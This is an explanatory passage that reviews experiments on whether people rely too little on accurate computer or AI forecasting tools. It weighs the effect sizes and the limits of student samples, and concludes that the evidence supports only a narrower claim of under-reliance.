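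The best support for this claim comes from three experiments that paid participants for accuracy and found that they relied on the tool less than would have earned them the most. In one, students without practice moved only about halfway towards the good tool's share-price forecasts, when a student whose own error was 8% would have done best to move 73% to 91% of the way. Filiz and colleagues' students used a computer for only 46% of their forecasts, although it was right 70% of the time. Participants in the study by He and colleagues made about 55% of their loan decisions correctly, when accepting every recommendation would have given them 70%.

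Tse and colleagues point out that when earlier studies told people how well an algorithm performed, the algorithm was always designed to beat them or to match the human adviser. If a tool is better than its users and they can't spot its mistakes, they can only err by relying on it too little, so such studies together will make under-reliance look like a general habit. When Tse and colleagues included a poor tool in their own experiment, students relied on it too much.

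None of the three experiments included a matched human adviser, so they can't show that people resist AI forecasts in particular. People also give human advice too little weight, and the participants might have resisted a human forecaster with the same record just as much. MIT Sloan (2025) describes a review of 163 studies, with more than 80,000 participants, which found that people prefer AI to humans when they think AI is more capable and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. It lists forecasting stock trends as a task for which people readily turn to AI. People can prefer AI to humans and still rely on both too little.

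The mistake cost participants more in some tasks than in others. Filiz and colleagues' students gave up about 15% of what they could have expected to earn. In the free share-price task, students with the good tool and no practice finished with an average error of 7.3%, compared with 6.9% for the tool itself on the same charts. Adopting every one of the tool's forecasts would have earned them at most about 28 yen more on each chart that counted towards payment, although a skilful mix of their own forecasts and the tool's might have earned more.

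The sample for the share-price result was large enough to rule out chance as the explanation for a shortfall of at least 0.2, since the average shift rate of 0.515 had a standard error of about 0.03. The story about the company can't explain the shortfall either, because students in the rerun had nearly the same average rate, 0.514. But all three experiments used students or online workers, so they don't show how professional investors would behave.

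The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that, in several paid tasks, students and online participants gave too little weight to advice from a computer tool that was more accurate than they were. All three experiments were published by 2024, and the newer evidence is less consistent. In the pension experiment, people moved less than halfway toward an AI's recommendation, but there was no single right answer to compare their choices with. In the fund experiment, which did have a right answer, nearly nine in ten people chose the better fund when a chatbot promoted it.
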